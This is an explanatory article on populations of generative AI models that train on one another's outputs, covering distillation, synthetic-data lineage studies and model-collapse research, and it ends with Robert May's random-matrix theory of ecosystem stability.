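# Stability and selection in populations of AI models that feed on each other's outputs

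## How AI models come to feed on one another's outputs

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large collection of examples and produces new material of the same kind, such as text, images or computer code. For years, people produced almost all of the examples. Developers now also use existing models to write, sort and grade training text, and they turn old models into new ones, so the models in circulation form a population whose members affect one another. Ecologists have studied for about a century when a community of interacting species reaches a stable state, loses members or collapses. Some of their results apply to AI models, and others rest on assumptions that don't hold for them. Much depends on exactly how one model's output reaches another.

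*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers build these models in stages by deep learning. Each model is a network of simple processing units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for a particular task. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Developers may also reward the model for outputs that people or automatic checks rate as good.

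Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on reasoning written out by its model DeepSeek-R1, at a reported cost of about $10,000. Some researchers have distilled models with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation requires an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push the best models further, as Bengio and colleagues point out. But it spreads their abilities quickly and cheaply, even when the teacher's owner keeps its weights secret.

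### The feeding links

A feeding link is any route by which one model's output becomes input to another model's training or work. Some links form by accident, because developers get much of their training text by automatically copying (scraping) public web pages, which now include text that models wrote. In December 2023, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a user's request by citing the policy of OpenAI, which makes the rival chatbot ChatGPT. The Hindu reported that Igor Babushkin, an xAI engineer, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT outputs and that the company had accidentally picked some up.

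Anthropic documented a similar accident in more detail in the 2025 system card, or technical report, for its model Claude Opus 4. An early version of the model sometimes mentioned "Jones Foods", a fictional chicken company from an earlier Anthropic experiment. About 150,000 public transcripts from that experiment had ended up in the pre-training data without the instructions that set up the fiction, and the model learned to make up the missing instructions. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traces the text to Claude 3, an older Anthropic model. The fix also used one model to shape another: Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 on answers based on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the transcripts had not influenced. The odd behaviour largely went away. Estimates of how much of the web is now written by models differ, but this case involved a single dataset, and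 Anthropic attributed the effect to its size and distinctive format.

Other developers deliberately use synthetic data, which is training data produced by an AI model rather than by people. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Orca, a language model whose developers fine-tuned it on a large set of instructions and responses generated by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Microsoft also used synthetic data to pre-train its Phi models. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), the company combined 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of selected web text with 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises from GPT-3.5 to train Phi-1.

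Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same method at a far larger scale. The smallest model in the family was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens in two phases. The first used mostly web pages that language models had helped to filter, and the second mixed an even more strictly filtered subset with synthetic text meant to teach logical reasoning. The model has 3.8 billion weights and scored 68.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 71.4 for GPT-3.5. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives a reason for using more synthetic data, reporting that as Microsoft's synthetic data grew in size and complexity, the benefit of using any other data shrank somewhat for models of that size.

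Synthetic text can also reach a model through another company's dataset. NVIDIA used DeepSeek models and Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write a dataset of questions and worked solutions. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that was then trained on this dataset. Tracing its training data back only one step would show the link to NVIDIA but not the one to Alibaba.

A model can influence another's training without writing any of the training text. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traces one such chain from Meta's Llama 3 to SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. Llama 3 rated texts for educational value. Developers trained a small classifier on those ratings and used it to filter mathematical web pages into a dataset called FineMath, which was then used to train SmolLM3. Even if people wrote every page that passed the filter, Llama's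 ratings helped determine which pages passed. SmolLM3's model card does not name Llama as an upstream source. A model can also influence training by grading responses. When the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B judged responses to prompts that had no checkable answer, so its verdicts affected which responses earned a reward.

A derived model starts from the weights of an existing model, which a developer then trains further or alters. NVIDIA's release *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) includes a reward model, Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM, which scores another model's answers during training. NVIDIA made it by further training a Qwen3 model on data about which answers people prefer, then used it to grade its own new model. Qwen3's weights therefore influenced the rewards used to train Nemotron.

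Finally, models take in one another's output while performing tasks. In Microsoft's safety tests of Phi-3, GPT-4 played the user over several turns of conversation and then evaluated Phi-3's replies. Similarly, Adhikesaven and colleagues traced their chains with a tool in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code proposed each link and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked it against the documents. These exchanges don't change the models' weights, so their effect ends with the task unless somebody keeps the transcripts and trains on them, which is how the Jones Foods material got into Claude Opus 4.

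Starting from four well-documented releases, Adhikesaven and colleagues traced a web of 2,526 models and datasets joined by 9,112 links. They had verified 1,654 of the links that led to one of the four releases. In 350 of these, something upstream, usually a model, had generated, filtered or otherwise transformed training data, while only 28 involved weights passing from one model to another. That ratio probably understates weight inheritance in the wider population, because the makers of the four releases document their data unusually fully, whereas public repositories hold many derived models with hardly any documentation. The finding that most links cross organisational lines seems more likely to hold. For each of the four releases, between 75 and 82 percent of the links began outside the organisation that made it. The links also converge on a few suppliers, such as Qwen, whose models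 fed directly into the training side of 167 other models and datasets.

Hong and colleagues mapped 15 families of models by hand and found 2,778 links, in chains of up to nine steps. Some chains form loops. Meta, for example, repeatedly trained a version of Llama 3.1 on its own outputs. This can lead to model collapse, in which models trained on model output over successive generations lose rare content and, later, quality. Both studies could count only what developers disclose. The map for Olmo 3 has 681 nodes and the one for GPT-4 has 38, a difference that reflects OpenAI's secrecy far more than any independence of GPT-4.

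Even careful developers can lose track of where their training data came from. The Olmo 3 team avoided using Llama directly because of its licence, but some of their training prompts came from a dataset that drew on a second dataset, whose prompts Llama 3.1 had rewritten.

### The human data that models share

Models can resemble one another without training on each other's outputs, because they learned from the same human writing. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, compared the training sources that developers had published for nine language models. OpenAI listed Common Crawl, Wikipedia, two collections of books and a set of web pages for GPT-3. Meta's list for the first Llama also includes Common Crawl, Wikipedia and books, along with scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. Google's PaLM and Microsoft's Phi-2 drew on Common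 Crawl too. The comparison ends around 2023, when developers mostly stopped naming their sources. Meta's description of Llama 4's data mentions little beyond public material, licensed data and information from its own products.

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of the web, is the largest shared source. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at more than 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added every month. Each team filters the archive differently, so the resulting training sets are not necessarily identical. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found that two teams working independently had kept the same 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish. In Arabic, one pair of datasets shared 9.16 billion tokens and another pair only 0.41 billion.

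The smaller datasets used after pre-training are also derived from one another. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) started with 83 influential datasets and found a network of 430 related ones, with 971 links connecting datasets to those derived from them.

Similarity between two models is therefore weak evidence that one was trained on the other's outputs. If both give the same unusual answer, one may have learned it from the other, or both may have learned it from the same Wikipedia article.

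### Food webs and three meanings of stability

Ecologists describe a community by its food web, the network of who eats whom. In a lake, water fleas eat algae, minnows eat water fleas, and pike eat minnows. If births and deaths balance for every species, the populations stay constant, and the lake is in a resting state. A disturbance, such as a dry summer or a disease among the minnows, pushes the populations away from that state. The resting state is locally stable if the populations return to it after a small disturbance.

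Wei and colleagues apply these definitions to models that developers retrain in rounds on a mixture of real data and one another's output. Let Θ stand for the weights of all the models together and G for one round of retraining. A resting state, or fixed point, is a set of weights that another round leaves unchanged, so Θ = G(Θ). It is locally stable if models that start slightly away from it move closer to it over further rounds.

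People who call such a system stable may mean that it returns after a disturbance, as just described, that all its members survive for a long time, or that it stays diverse. For models, the relevant diversity is system diversity, which is how much the models differ from one another, as distinct from the variety within one model's output.

None of the three guarantees the others. Hare and lynx populations can cycle for decades, with both species surviving even though their numbers never settle. Local stability covers only small disturbances, so a lake that recovers from one dry summer may lose its pike after five in a row. A group of models might all settle on nearly the same output and return to it quickly after every disturbance, with every model still in use but hardly any diversity left.

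The cause of the recovery also matters. Claude Opus 4 mostly recovered from the Jones Foods transcripts because engineers noticed the problem and added a remedial dataset, whereas a locally stable lake recovers through the interactions among its species, without anyone intervening.

Applying ecological theory to AI models requires deciding what counts as a species and what counts as eating. The usual analogies are inexact in places.

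| In ecology | Among AI models | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Species | A model, or a family of versions such as Llama | Developers can merge the weights of separate models |
| Abundance | How much people and other models use it | A model that nobody runs any more can still be present in training data |
| Food | Training data and working input, from people or from models | Use does not consume it |
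| Reproduction | Copies, derived models, new versions, distilled students | A student can have many teachers, some of them competitors' products |

The largest difference, which the entry for food hides, is that a model is not used up when another model "eats" its output. Llama was the same after SmolLM3's training as before, and the same ratings could be used to train a thousand more models. A teacher can be harmed only indirectly, for example when a cheap student draws away its users. When a pike eats a minnow, the pike gains and the minnow is gone. If pike multiply, minnows grow scarce, the pike go hungry and their numbers fall again, which does much to hold both populations in check. So a result that relies on predators depleting their prey does not carry over to models until someone shows what else could limit their populations.

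People decide which models to train, run and withdraw, though how far this gives them control over selection is disputed. They also decide which models' outputs are used to build others. Developers gave reasons for about a thousand of the links that Hong and colleagues recorded, most often that they wanted more diverse data or better downstream results. Sometimes the reason is legal. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that, for three of Olmo 3's datasets, the Allen Institute copied existing recipes but replaced the original teacher models with Qwen models because Qwen's licence is more permissive.

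## One model trained on its own output

The smallest feeding loop contains one model. Meta created such a loop deliberately when it repeatedly trained a version of Llama 3.1 on its own outputs, and a developer creates one by accident when it scrapes web data that includes its earlier models' outputs. Researchers have studied this self-consuming training more thoroughly than any larger population, mainly to learn whether it ends in model collapse. Their answers differ sharply, mostly because they made different assumptions about what happens to the old data after each round, and partly because they defined collapse differently.

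### An experiment with Wikipedia text

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature, made this worry widely known. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a new dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another in the same way, and continued for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

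They scored each generation by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. OPT-125m began at 115, and fine-tuning on the real articles brought it down to 34, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Later generations that saw no original data did worse. The paper reports the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is ambiguous because the first model already stood at 34. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examine the preprint's curves and describe perplexity rising, then falling to a plateau 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's level. In another set of runs, models deteriorated only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data.

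The damage is easier to see in the generated text. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, with some invented facts. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues suspected repetition might be the cause, so they penalised repeated phrases, but perplexity doubled. Beam search probably made the damage worse. It looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so each dataset contained more typical text than random samples from the model would have.

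Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error that compound over generations. Statistical error, the main one, arises because a finite sample leaves out parts of the distribution by chance. Expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the data's distribution, such as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may miss the best available fit even with unlimited data.

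### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

A bell curve is simple enough to isolate the statistical error. Two numbers describe it: a mean, and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Draw 100 values from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 values from the new curve, and continue. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the curve that makes the sample most probable, and its variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate comes out slightly too small. For n samples per generation,

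expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance.

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1 percent each generation. After 100 generations, it is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of the original.

Most runs do worse than that. The variance changes by a random factor every round, and a few runs in which it grew pull the average up. In the median run, only about 13 percent of the variance remains. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate, so the expected variance no longer shrinks. Individual runs still tend to lose variance, because a variance that loses 10 percent and then gains 10 percent ends at 99 percent of where it began. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

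The tails of the curve thin out long before the middle does. About one draw in 370 from the original curve falls more than three standard deviations from its centre. Once the variance has fallen to 37 percent of its original value, only about one draw in 1.4 million falls that far out, provided the centre has not moved. The share of draws more than one original standard deviation out falls much less, from 32 percent to 10 percent.

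Rare words and facts are more like separate items than points on a curve, and they are lost more abruptly. Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its last sample. An item that appeared once in a sample of n has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next sample, however large n is, and an item that has dropped out can never return. (This matches the earlier figure because both come from the same formula, (1 − 1/n)ⁿ.) Common items last much longer, but eventually only one item remains, and each item's chance of being the last one equals its share at the start.

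Biologists know this process as the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, in which gene variants disappear from a small population by chance, without selection against them. The same mathematics applies exactly to a model that only copies frequencies. A real language model also generalises, so it can write sentences that were not in its training examples, and some lost content may come back. But it can also add errors. The later OPT-125m generations produced text that the first model would almost never have written, which widened the tails of the distribution while genuine rare content disappeared.

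### Replacing data and accumulating it

In the bell-curve loop, and in the OPT-125m runs without original data, each generation's output replaces all the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that training sets grow, because new synthetic text joins the old text on the web without deleting it. They compared the two arrangements by training small language models, of 9 million to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Every round they sampled a new set of stories from the latest model, either discarded or kept the old stories, and trained a new model from scratch. When they discarded the old stories, the error on held-out stories rose round after round for every size and type of model, but when they kept them, it stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this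 test, so "real" here means only the data the loop started with.

A larger training set doesn't explain the difference. When the team discarded old stories but generated enough new ones each round to match the size of the accumulated dataset, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

Linear regression shows where the bound comes from. In each round, the latest fitted coefficients plus fresh random noise generate a new batch of labels for the same inputs. If the new batch replaces the old one, the next fit equals the last fit plus a new error, e. These errors add up, so after n rounds the expected squared error is n times that of a single fit to real data. If the batches accumulate, the fit in round n averages over n batches. The earlier batches average to the previous fit and only the newest adds new noise, so the fit moves by e/n. The expected squared error then grows by 1/n² of a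 single fit's error. Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the total stays below about 1.645 times the error of a single fit.

| Old data | Error added in round n | Total after 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a synthetic batch of the same size | 1 | 100 | Grows steadily |
| Replaced by a synthetic set n times as large | 1/n | 5.2 | Grows ever more slowly, without limit |
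| Kept, with each new batch added | 1/n² | 1.63 | Stays below 1.65 |

(The error of one fit to real data counts as 1.)

After 100 rounds, the real batch makes up only 1 percent of the accumulated data, but it still keeps the fit from drifting away. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) strengthens the results for regression and bell curves from convergence on average to convergence with probability 1, and shows that collapse follows unless the data grow fast enough or stay in the dataset. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulation also prevents collapse in a broad class of models fitted by maximum likelihood. Under standard assumptions, this holds even as the real share approaches zero, provided that the number of samples per round increases very slowly with the number of rounds. The paper also constructs artificial cases that break these assumptions, in which collapse can be arbitrarily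 fast even though data accumulate.

Rare features can also disappear even when average error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a different kind of model, a variational autoencoder, on 200,000 photographs of faces. When they replaced the earlier data with each model's output, every generated face eventually looked alike. When they added the output to the earlier data instead, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details like glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear, and the error rose slowly. They also cite contradictory evidence from Martínez and colleagues, who saw rapid deterioration despite accumulating data, with another type of model and a much smaller dataset.

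### How much real data is enough

If a developer keeps mixing in real data, the loop can have a resting state, and the question becomes whether that state is locally stable. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, let λ stand for the amount of synthetic data per unit of real data. They proved that the loop is stable if the first model is good enough and

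λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type, α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values, and L bounds how much that sharpness varies between examples. If a model of the chosen type can match the data perfectly, ε = 0 and the condition allows fewer than one synthetic example for every two real ones.

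Estimating a single mean from unlimited samples shows why real data stabilise the loop. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the true mean and the current estimate, so any deviation shrinks by the factor λ/(1 + λ) in each round, where λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data. With equal amounts of each, the deviation halves. With synthetic data alone the factor is 1, so deviations don't shrink, and with finite samples the estimate drifts at random. The factor stays below 1 for any fixed share of real data, so the proof's limit of 1/2 on λ is conservative. Bertrand and colleagues exceeded that limit when they retrained an image model on half real and half synthetic faces, and it produced images about as good as when it was retrained on real faces. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof has each model start from its predecessor's weights, and they know of no leading model trained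 that way.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion by asking another question. They fitted a linear regression to a mixture of real and synthetic data and asked how the error changes as the dataset grows. When the data far outnumber the d coefficients to be fitted, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²,

where σ² is the noise in the labels, n the total number of examples, p the synthetic share, and c² the average squared gap between the synthetic source's answers and the true ones. More data shrinks the left-hand term and leaves the other untouched. Unless the synthetic share goes to zero, the error levels off, and this levelling off is what Dohmatob and colleagues call strong collapse.

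Their abstract gives 1 percent as an example of a share that can cause it. In the formula, with σ² and c² both equal to 1, a 1 percent share adds 0.0001 to the error. The ordinary error falls to that level only when the dataset has 10,000 examples for every coefficient. That floor matters to a developer who hopes to keep gaining from larger datasets, but it is far from gibberish. Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor, and the best weight tends to zero as data become plentiful. In a test with GPT-2 models on children's stories, moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. Dohmatob and colleagues expect the improvement to plateau eventually, but their runs were too short to show this.

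The two results are compatible. Dohmatob and colleagues compare a mixed dataset with an equally large real one, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing from round to round. The error can stop growing and still remain higher than it would have been with only real data.

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) gives a third answer, which attracted press attention in 2026. It studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. The models it analyses collapse when trained by maximum likelihood on their own samples alone, but adding one outside data point per round can be enough to prevent this, even if the synthetic sample is enormous. This is because sampling noise and the pull of the outside point both weaken in proportion to the size of the synthetic sample, so their relative strength stays the same.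 Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb that one migrant per generation keeps an isolated population from losing most of its genetic variety, whatever the population's size.

*Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (King's College London, 2026), which announced the study's publication in Physical Review Letters, states that a single outside data point may be enough to prevent collapse "in all cases". But according to the paper, whether and how much outside data help depends on the model and on where the data come from. Avoiding collapse here also means only that the model doesn't freeze in an extreme state. In the simple case of estimating a mean, adding m real observations per round leaves the estimate about as accurate as one based on 2m real observations and no synthetic data. With one real observation per round, the estimate is therefore about as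 accurate as one based on two real observations. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the one they analysed.

### Choosing which outputs to keep

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They can run generated code, check the answer to a mathematical problem or have another model grade an essay, and keep only what passes. A reliable check adds outside information, much as real data do, but it can't restore what the model has stopped producing, because filtering only removes outputs.

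The quality of the check therefore matters. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) cites a finding by Yi and colleagues (2025) that an external verifier brings early gains, which level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable. It also cites Qiao and colleagues (2026), who showed that biased selection can speed up collapse. Choosing outputs by human preference raises further problems, because people don't always prefer the accurate output.

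Without an external check, a developer might use the model's own confidence, but researchers disagree about whether to favour high or low confidence. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that keeping the outputs in which the model is confident prevents collapse in the setting it analyses. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. Ordinary training penalises a model more the less probability it gave each correct token. The paper's method, truncated cross-entropy, sets this penalty to zero for any token to which the model already gave a probability above, say, 90 percent, so training concentrates on the tokens the model predicts less confidently, which include the rare ones.

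Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reported a study in npj Artificial Intelligence with the headline result that a new training method let models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse. The study appears to be ForTIFAI, and the experiment behind that number is narrower than the headline. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma models over six stages. At each stage the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the team added a fixed amount of new human text. They then tested whether a one-billion-weight Llama model could tell true from false continuations of its training text, and counted a score below 75 percent as failure. On the part of the data that the models had rewritten at every stage, ordinary training failed between the first and second generations, and the new method failed after about three. The ratio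 between these two points is 2.3, but the paper's conclusion gives 1.7.

The paper's other scores are less encouraging. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the Llama model trained on Wikipedia text fell from 58.5 to 45.7 percent under ordinary training and from 61.8 to 48.4 percent under the new method. The new method started and ended with higher scores, but lost about as much. Its results are also sensitive to the threshold. In a bell-curve simulation, a threshold of 0.85 greatly slowed the loss of variance, but one of 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

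Sumit and colleagues examined how such remedies affect a model's confidence. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions and then trained it on its own answers, repeating this for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely moved, from 57.3 to 56.7 percent. But the model became more confident in its answers, and accuracy among the fifth in which it was most confident fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent, changes that an ordinary accuracy score would barely show.

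They traced the growing confidence to two settings that developers can change. The model trained on each answer twice, and it wrote its answers using a common sampling rule that excludes the least likely words. If a model instead samples exactly according to its own probabilities, its output matches its predictions on average, so training on that output should not systematically change them. In a single run with exact sampling and one pass over each answer, the variety of the model's output stayed flat. Such a loop could still lose variety by chance, as in the Wright–Fisher model, and five rounds would be too few to reveal slow losses.

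The same team tried both ways of using confidence. Truncated cross-entropy kept overall confidence near its starting level but did not improve the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers made overconfidence worse in the single test they ran. This result is compatible with Fu and colleagues' theorem, which concerns collapse, but it means that a filter can protect one property of a model while damaging another.

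### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Some concern average error and require any increase, a catastrophic increase or growth without bound. Others concern a loss of variety, such as the variance going to zero, distinct types of content merging, or rare content vanishing. Researchers have also used the term for the appearance of invented content and for a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

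The same results can therefore count as collapse or not, depending on the definition. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on its own output, its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Similarly, Schaeffer and colleagues read the OPT-125m experiment as collapse in the sense of invented content, but not in the sense of unbounded error or vanishing rare content. The experiment also counts as collapse if the term means any rise in error, because the error settled above the first model's level.

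Even for a bell curve, whether the error grows without limit depends on the choice of variance estimate. In Shumailov and colleagues' theorem, the variance vanishes and the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the drifting mean, not the vanishing tails. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the variance still vanishes, but the samples tighten quickly enough to keep the mean's expected drift, and therefore the error, bounded.

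Schaeffer and colleagues' second complaint is that the setup is unrealistic, because developers don't discard existing internet data after each model. Datasets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and filtering has improved. In the version with separate items, the expected number of rounds before total collapse, when only one item survives, rises in proportion to the number of samples. Since about a quadrillion tokens of public text are available, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse.

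That argument rules out total collapse but is much weaker evidence that the tails will survive. An item that occurs once in the dataset still has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the next round, whether the dataset holds a hundred tokens or a quadrillion. Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect average error to grow without bound, but they do expect rare content to be lost. They are unsure how much will be lost and how fast, and they warn that small social groups may be harmed disproportionately.

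A loop that stabilises may settle on something useful. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes generations of simplified networks that learn from generated data and stabilise on a structured dataset. Whether this extends to more realistic networks is an open question.

### What developers report

Developers have continued to train on text that models wrote or graded throughout this debate. Microsoft did so for Phi-4 in 2024, Anthropic for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and NVIDIA for Nemotron 3 Super and the makers of EngGPT2 in 2026. They report that the synthetic data usually come from a chosen teacher model, pass some check or are mixed with a large amount of other material. None of them describes training a model only on its predecessor's unfiltered output, the setup that does worst in the experiments.

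Leading models have continued to improve over the same period, which is good evidence that the methods developers actually use don't cause a collapse that quickly raises average error. This doesn't show that synthetic data did no harm, because developers also increased computing power, improved their filters and changed their training methods. A model could have improved and still gained less than it would have from an equally large supply of human text, so the improvement doesn't contradict Dohmatob and colleagues' result.

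Benchmark scores can also miss some losses because they average over a selected set of questions. The face generator stopped producing glasses while it still varied the main features, and Qwen3-1.7B became more confident in its wrong answers while its accuracy barely changed. To find such losses in a large model, a developer would have to identify material that was rare in the original human data and score each generation of the model on it separately.

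## Robert May's random ecosystems

Before 1972, most ecologists thought that a community with many species and many feeding links would be more stable than a simple one. Dunne's *Diversity/Complexity/Stability* traces the idea that "complexity begets stability" back at least to 1880, when ecology was just beginning as a separate field. Eugene Odum, Robert MacArthur and Charles Elton gave the idea its best-known form in the 1950s. MacArthur reasoned that a predator with many kinds of prey can switch when one grows scarce, so losing a single link does little harm. Hardly anyone had checked the idea with equations, because most ecologists of the time saw little use in mathematics.

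In 1970, Gardner and Ashby reported computer studies of randomly connected systems with 4, 7 and 10 variables. The systems stayed stable up to a critical density of connections and then abruptly became unstable. Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, calculated in 1972 where this transition occurs in large systems. He found that more species, more links or stronger effects between species make a random community less likely to be stable, the opposite of what ecologists expected.

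### The community matrix

May began with a community in its resting state and asked what happens after a small disturbance. Let xᵢ be the deviation of species i from its resting abundance, and let Mᵢⱼ be the effect of species j on species i. The deviations then change at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

The numbers Mᵢⱼ form the community matrix, which has one row and one column for each of the S species. Every diagonal entry is −1, so each species would return to its resting abundance if it were alone. This self-regulation can occur, for example, because crowding slows a species' growth. May chose each of the other entries at random. With probability C, the entry is drawn from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, so the effect is as likely to help as to harm. Otherwise the entry is zero, and species j has no direct effect on species i.

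On average, SC other species affect any given one. Their effects have random signs and partly cancel, so the combined effect grows only with the square root of their number, to about s√(SC). Self-regulation opposes it with strength 1. When s√(SC) exceeds 1, some pattern of deviations across the community reinforces itself and grows.

The eigenvalues of the matrix make this exact. Each one belongs to a pattern of deviations that keeps its shape as it grows, shrinks or oscillates, and the real part of the eigenvalue is the pattern's growth rate. The resting state is locally stable if every real part is negative. In a large random matrix of this kind, the eigenvalues fill a disc in the complex plane, centred on −1 with radius s√(SC). The whole disc lies on the negative side as long as

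s√(SC) < 1.

Suppose that s = 0.3 and C = 0.1. With 100 species, s√(SC) is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, and the community is almost surely stable. With 200 species, it is 0.3 × √20, or 1.34, and the community is almost surely unstable. The limit is 111 species. The outcome is nearly certain in each case because the matrix has so many random entries that their individual effects average out, and the transition becomes sharper as the community grows.

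S and C enter the formula only as a product, so a community can double its number of species without losing stability if it halves the share of pairs that interact. The arrangement of the links also matters. Using Gardner and Ashby's figures, May compared communities of 12 species with the same average number of links. Practically none of the communities were stable when links could connect any two species, but 35 percent were stable when links occurred only within three separate blocks of four species.

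### Predators, competitors and partners

Real species don't affect one another at random. When pike eat minnows, the pike gain and the minnows lose, so the two effects have opposite signs. In a community of two species whose effects on each other are a and b, the eigenvalues are −1 ± √(ab). If the species help each other or harm each other, ab is positive, and the community is unstable once ab exceeds 1. If one eats the other, ab is negative and its square root is imaginary, so the populations oscillate but always return to equilibrium, however strong the effects are.

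Allesina and Tang (2012) extended this to large webs in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*. Giving the two effects in each pair opposite signs squeezes May's disc into a tall, narrow ellipse, which can grow much larger before any eigenvalue has a positive real part. Giving them the same sign stretches the disc horizontally, so it reaches positive real parts sooner. If every interaction is positive, one eigenvalue also separates from the rest, because the effects on each species add up instead of cancelling. The table gives their criteria for normally distributed interaction strengths and the largest web each allows when C = 0.1 and self-regulation is 1.

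| Type of web | Stable while | Limit at s = 0.3 | Limit at s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | s√(SC) < 2.75 | about 840 species | about 3,370 |
| Random (May) | s√(SC) < 1 | 111 | 444 |
| Competition only | 1.56 s√(SC) + 0.08 s < 1 (for C = 0.1) | 43 | 178 |
| Competing and mutually helpful pairs, half each | s√(SC) < 0.61 | 41 | 165 |
| Mutual help only | 0.80 s(S − 1)C < 1 | 42 | 84 |

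Halving the interaction strength multiplies the limit by four or slightly more in every row except the last, where the limit only doubles because the effects all act in the same direction.

These formulas are approximations for large webs. With s = 0.25, the predator–prey formula gives a limit of 1,211 species, and Allesina and Tang's simulations gave 1,201. For mutual help, the formula gives 51 and the simulations gave 41. A more realistic structure, in which each species ate only prey within a certain range, as in a standard model of real food webs, lowered the limit for predator–prey webs from 1,201 to 461 species.

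Weak links turned out to destabilise predator–prey webs, though ecologists had generally thought them stabilising. They do stabilise competitive and mutualistic webs. The width of the predator–prey ellipse is 1 − (m/s)² times that of May's disc, where m is the average size of an effect regardless of sign. If a web has many weak links and a few strong ones, m is small compared with s, and the ellipse is nearly as wide as the disc. If all effects are nearly the same size, m approaches s and the ellipse becomes very thin, so a tightly coupled predator–prey web can be stable at any size.

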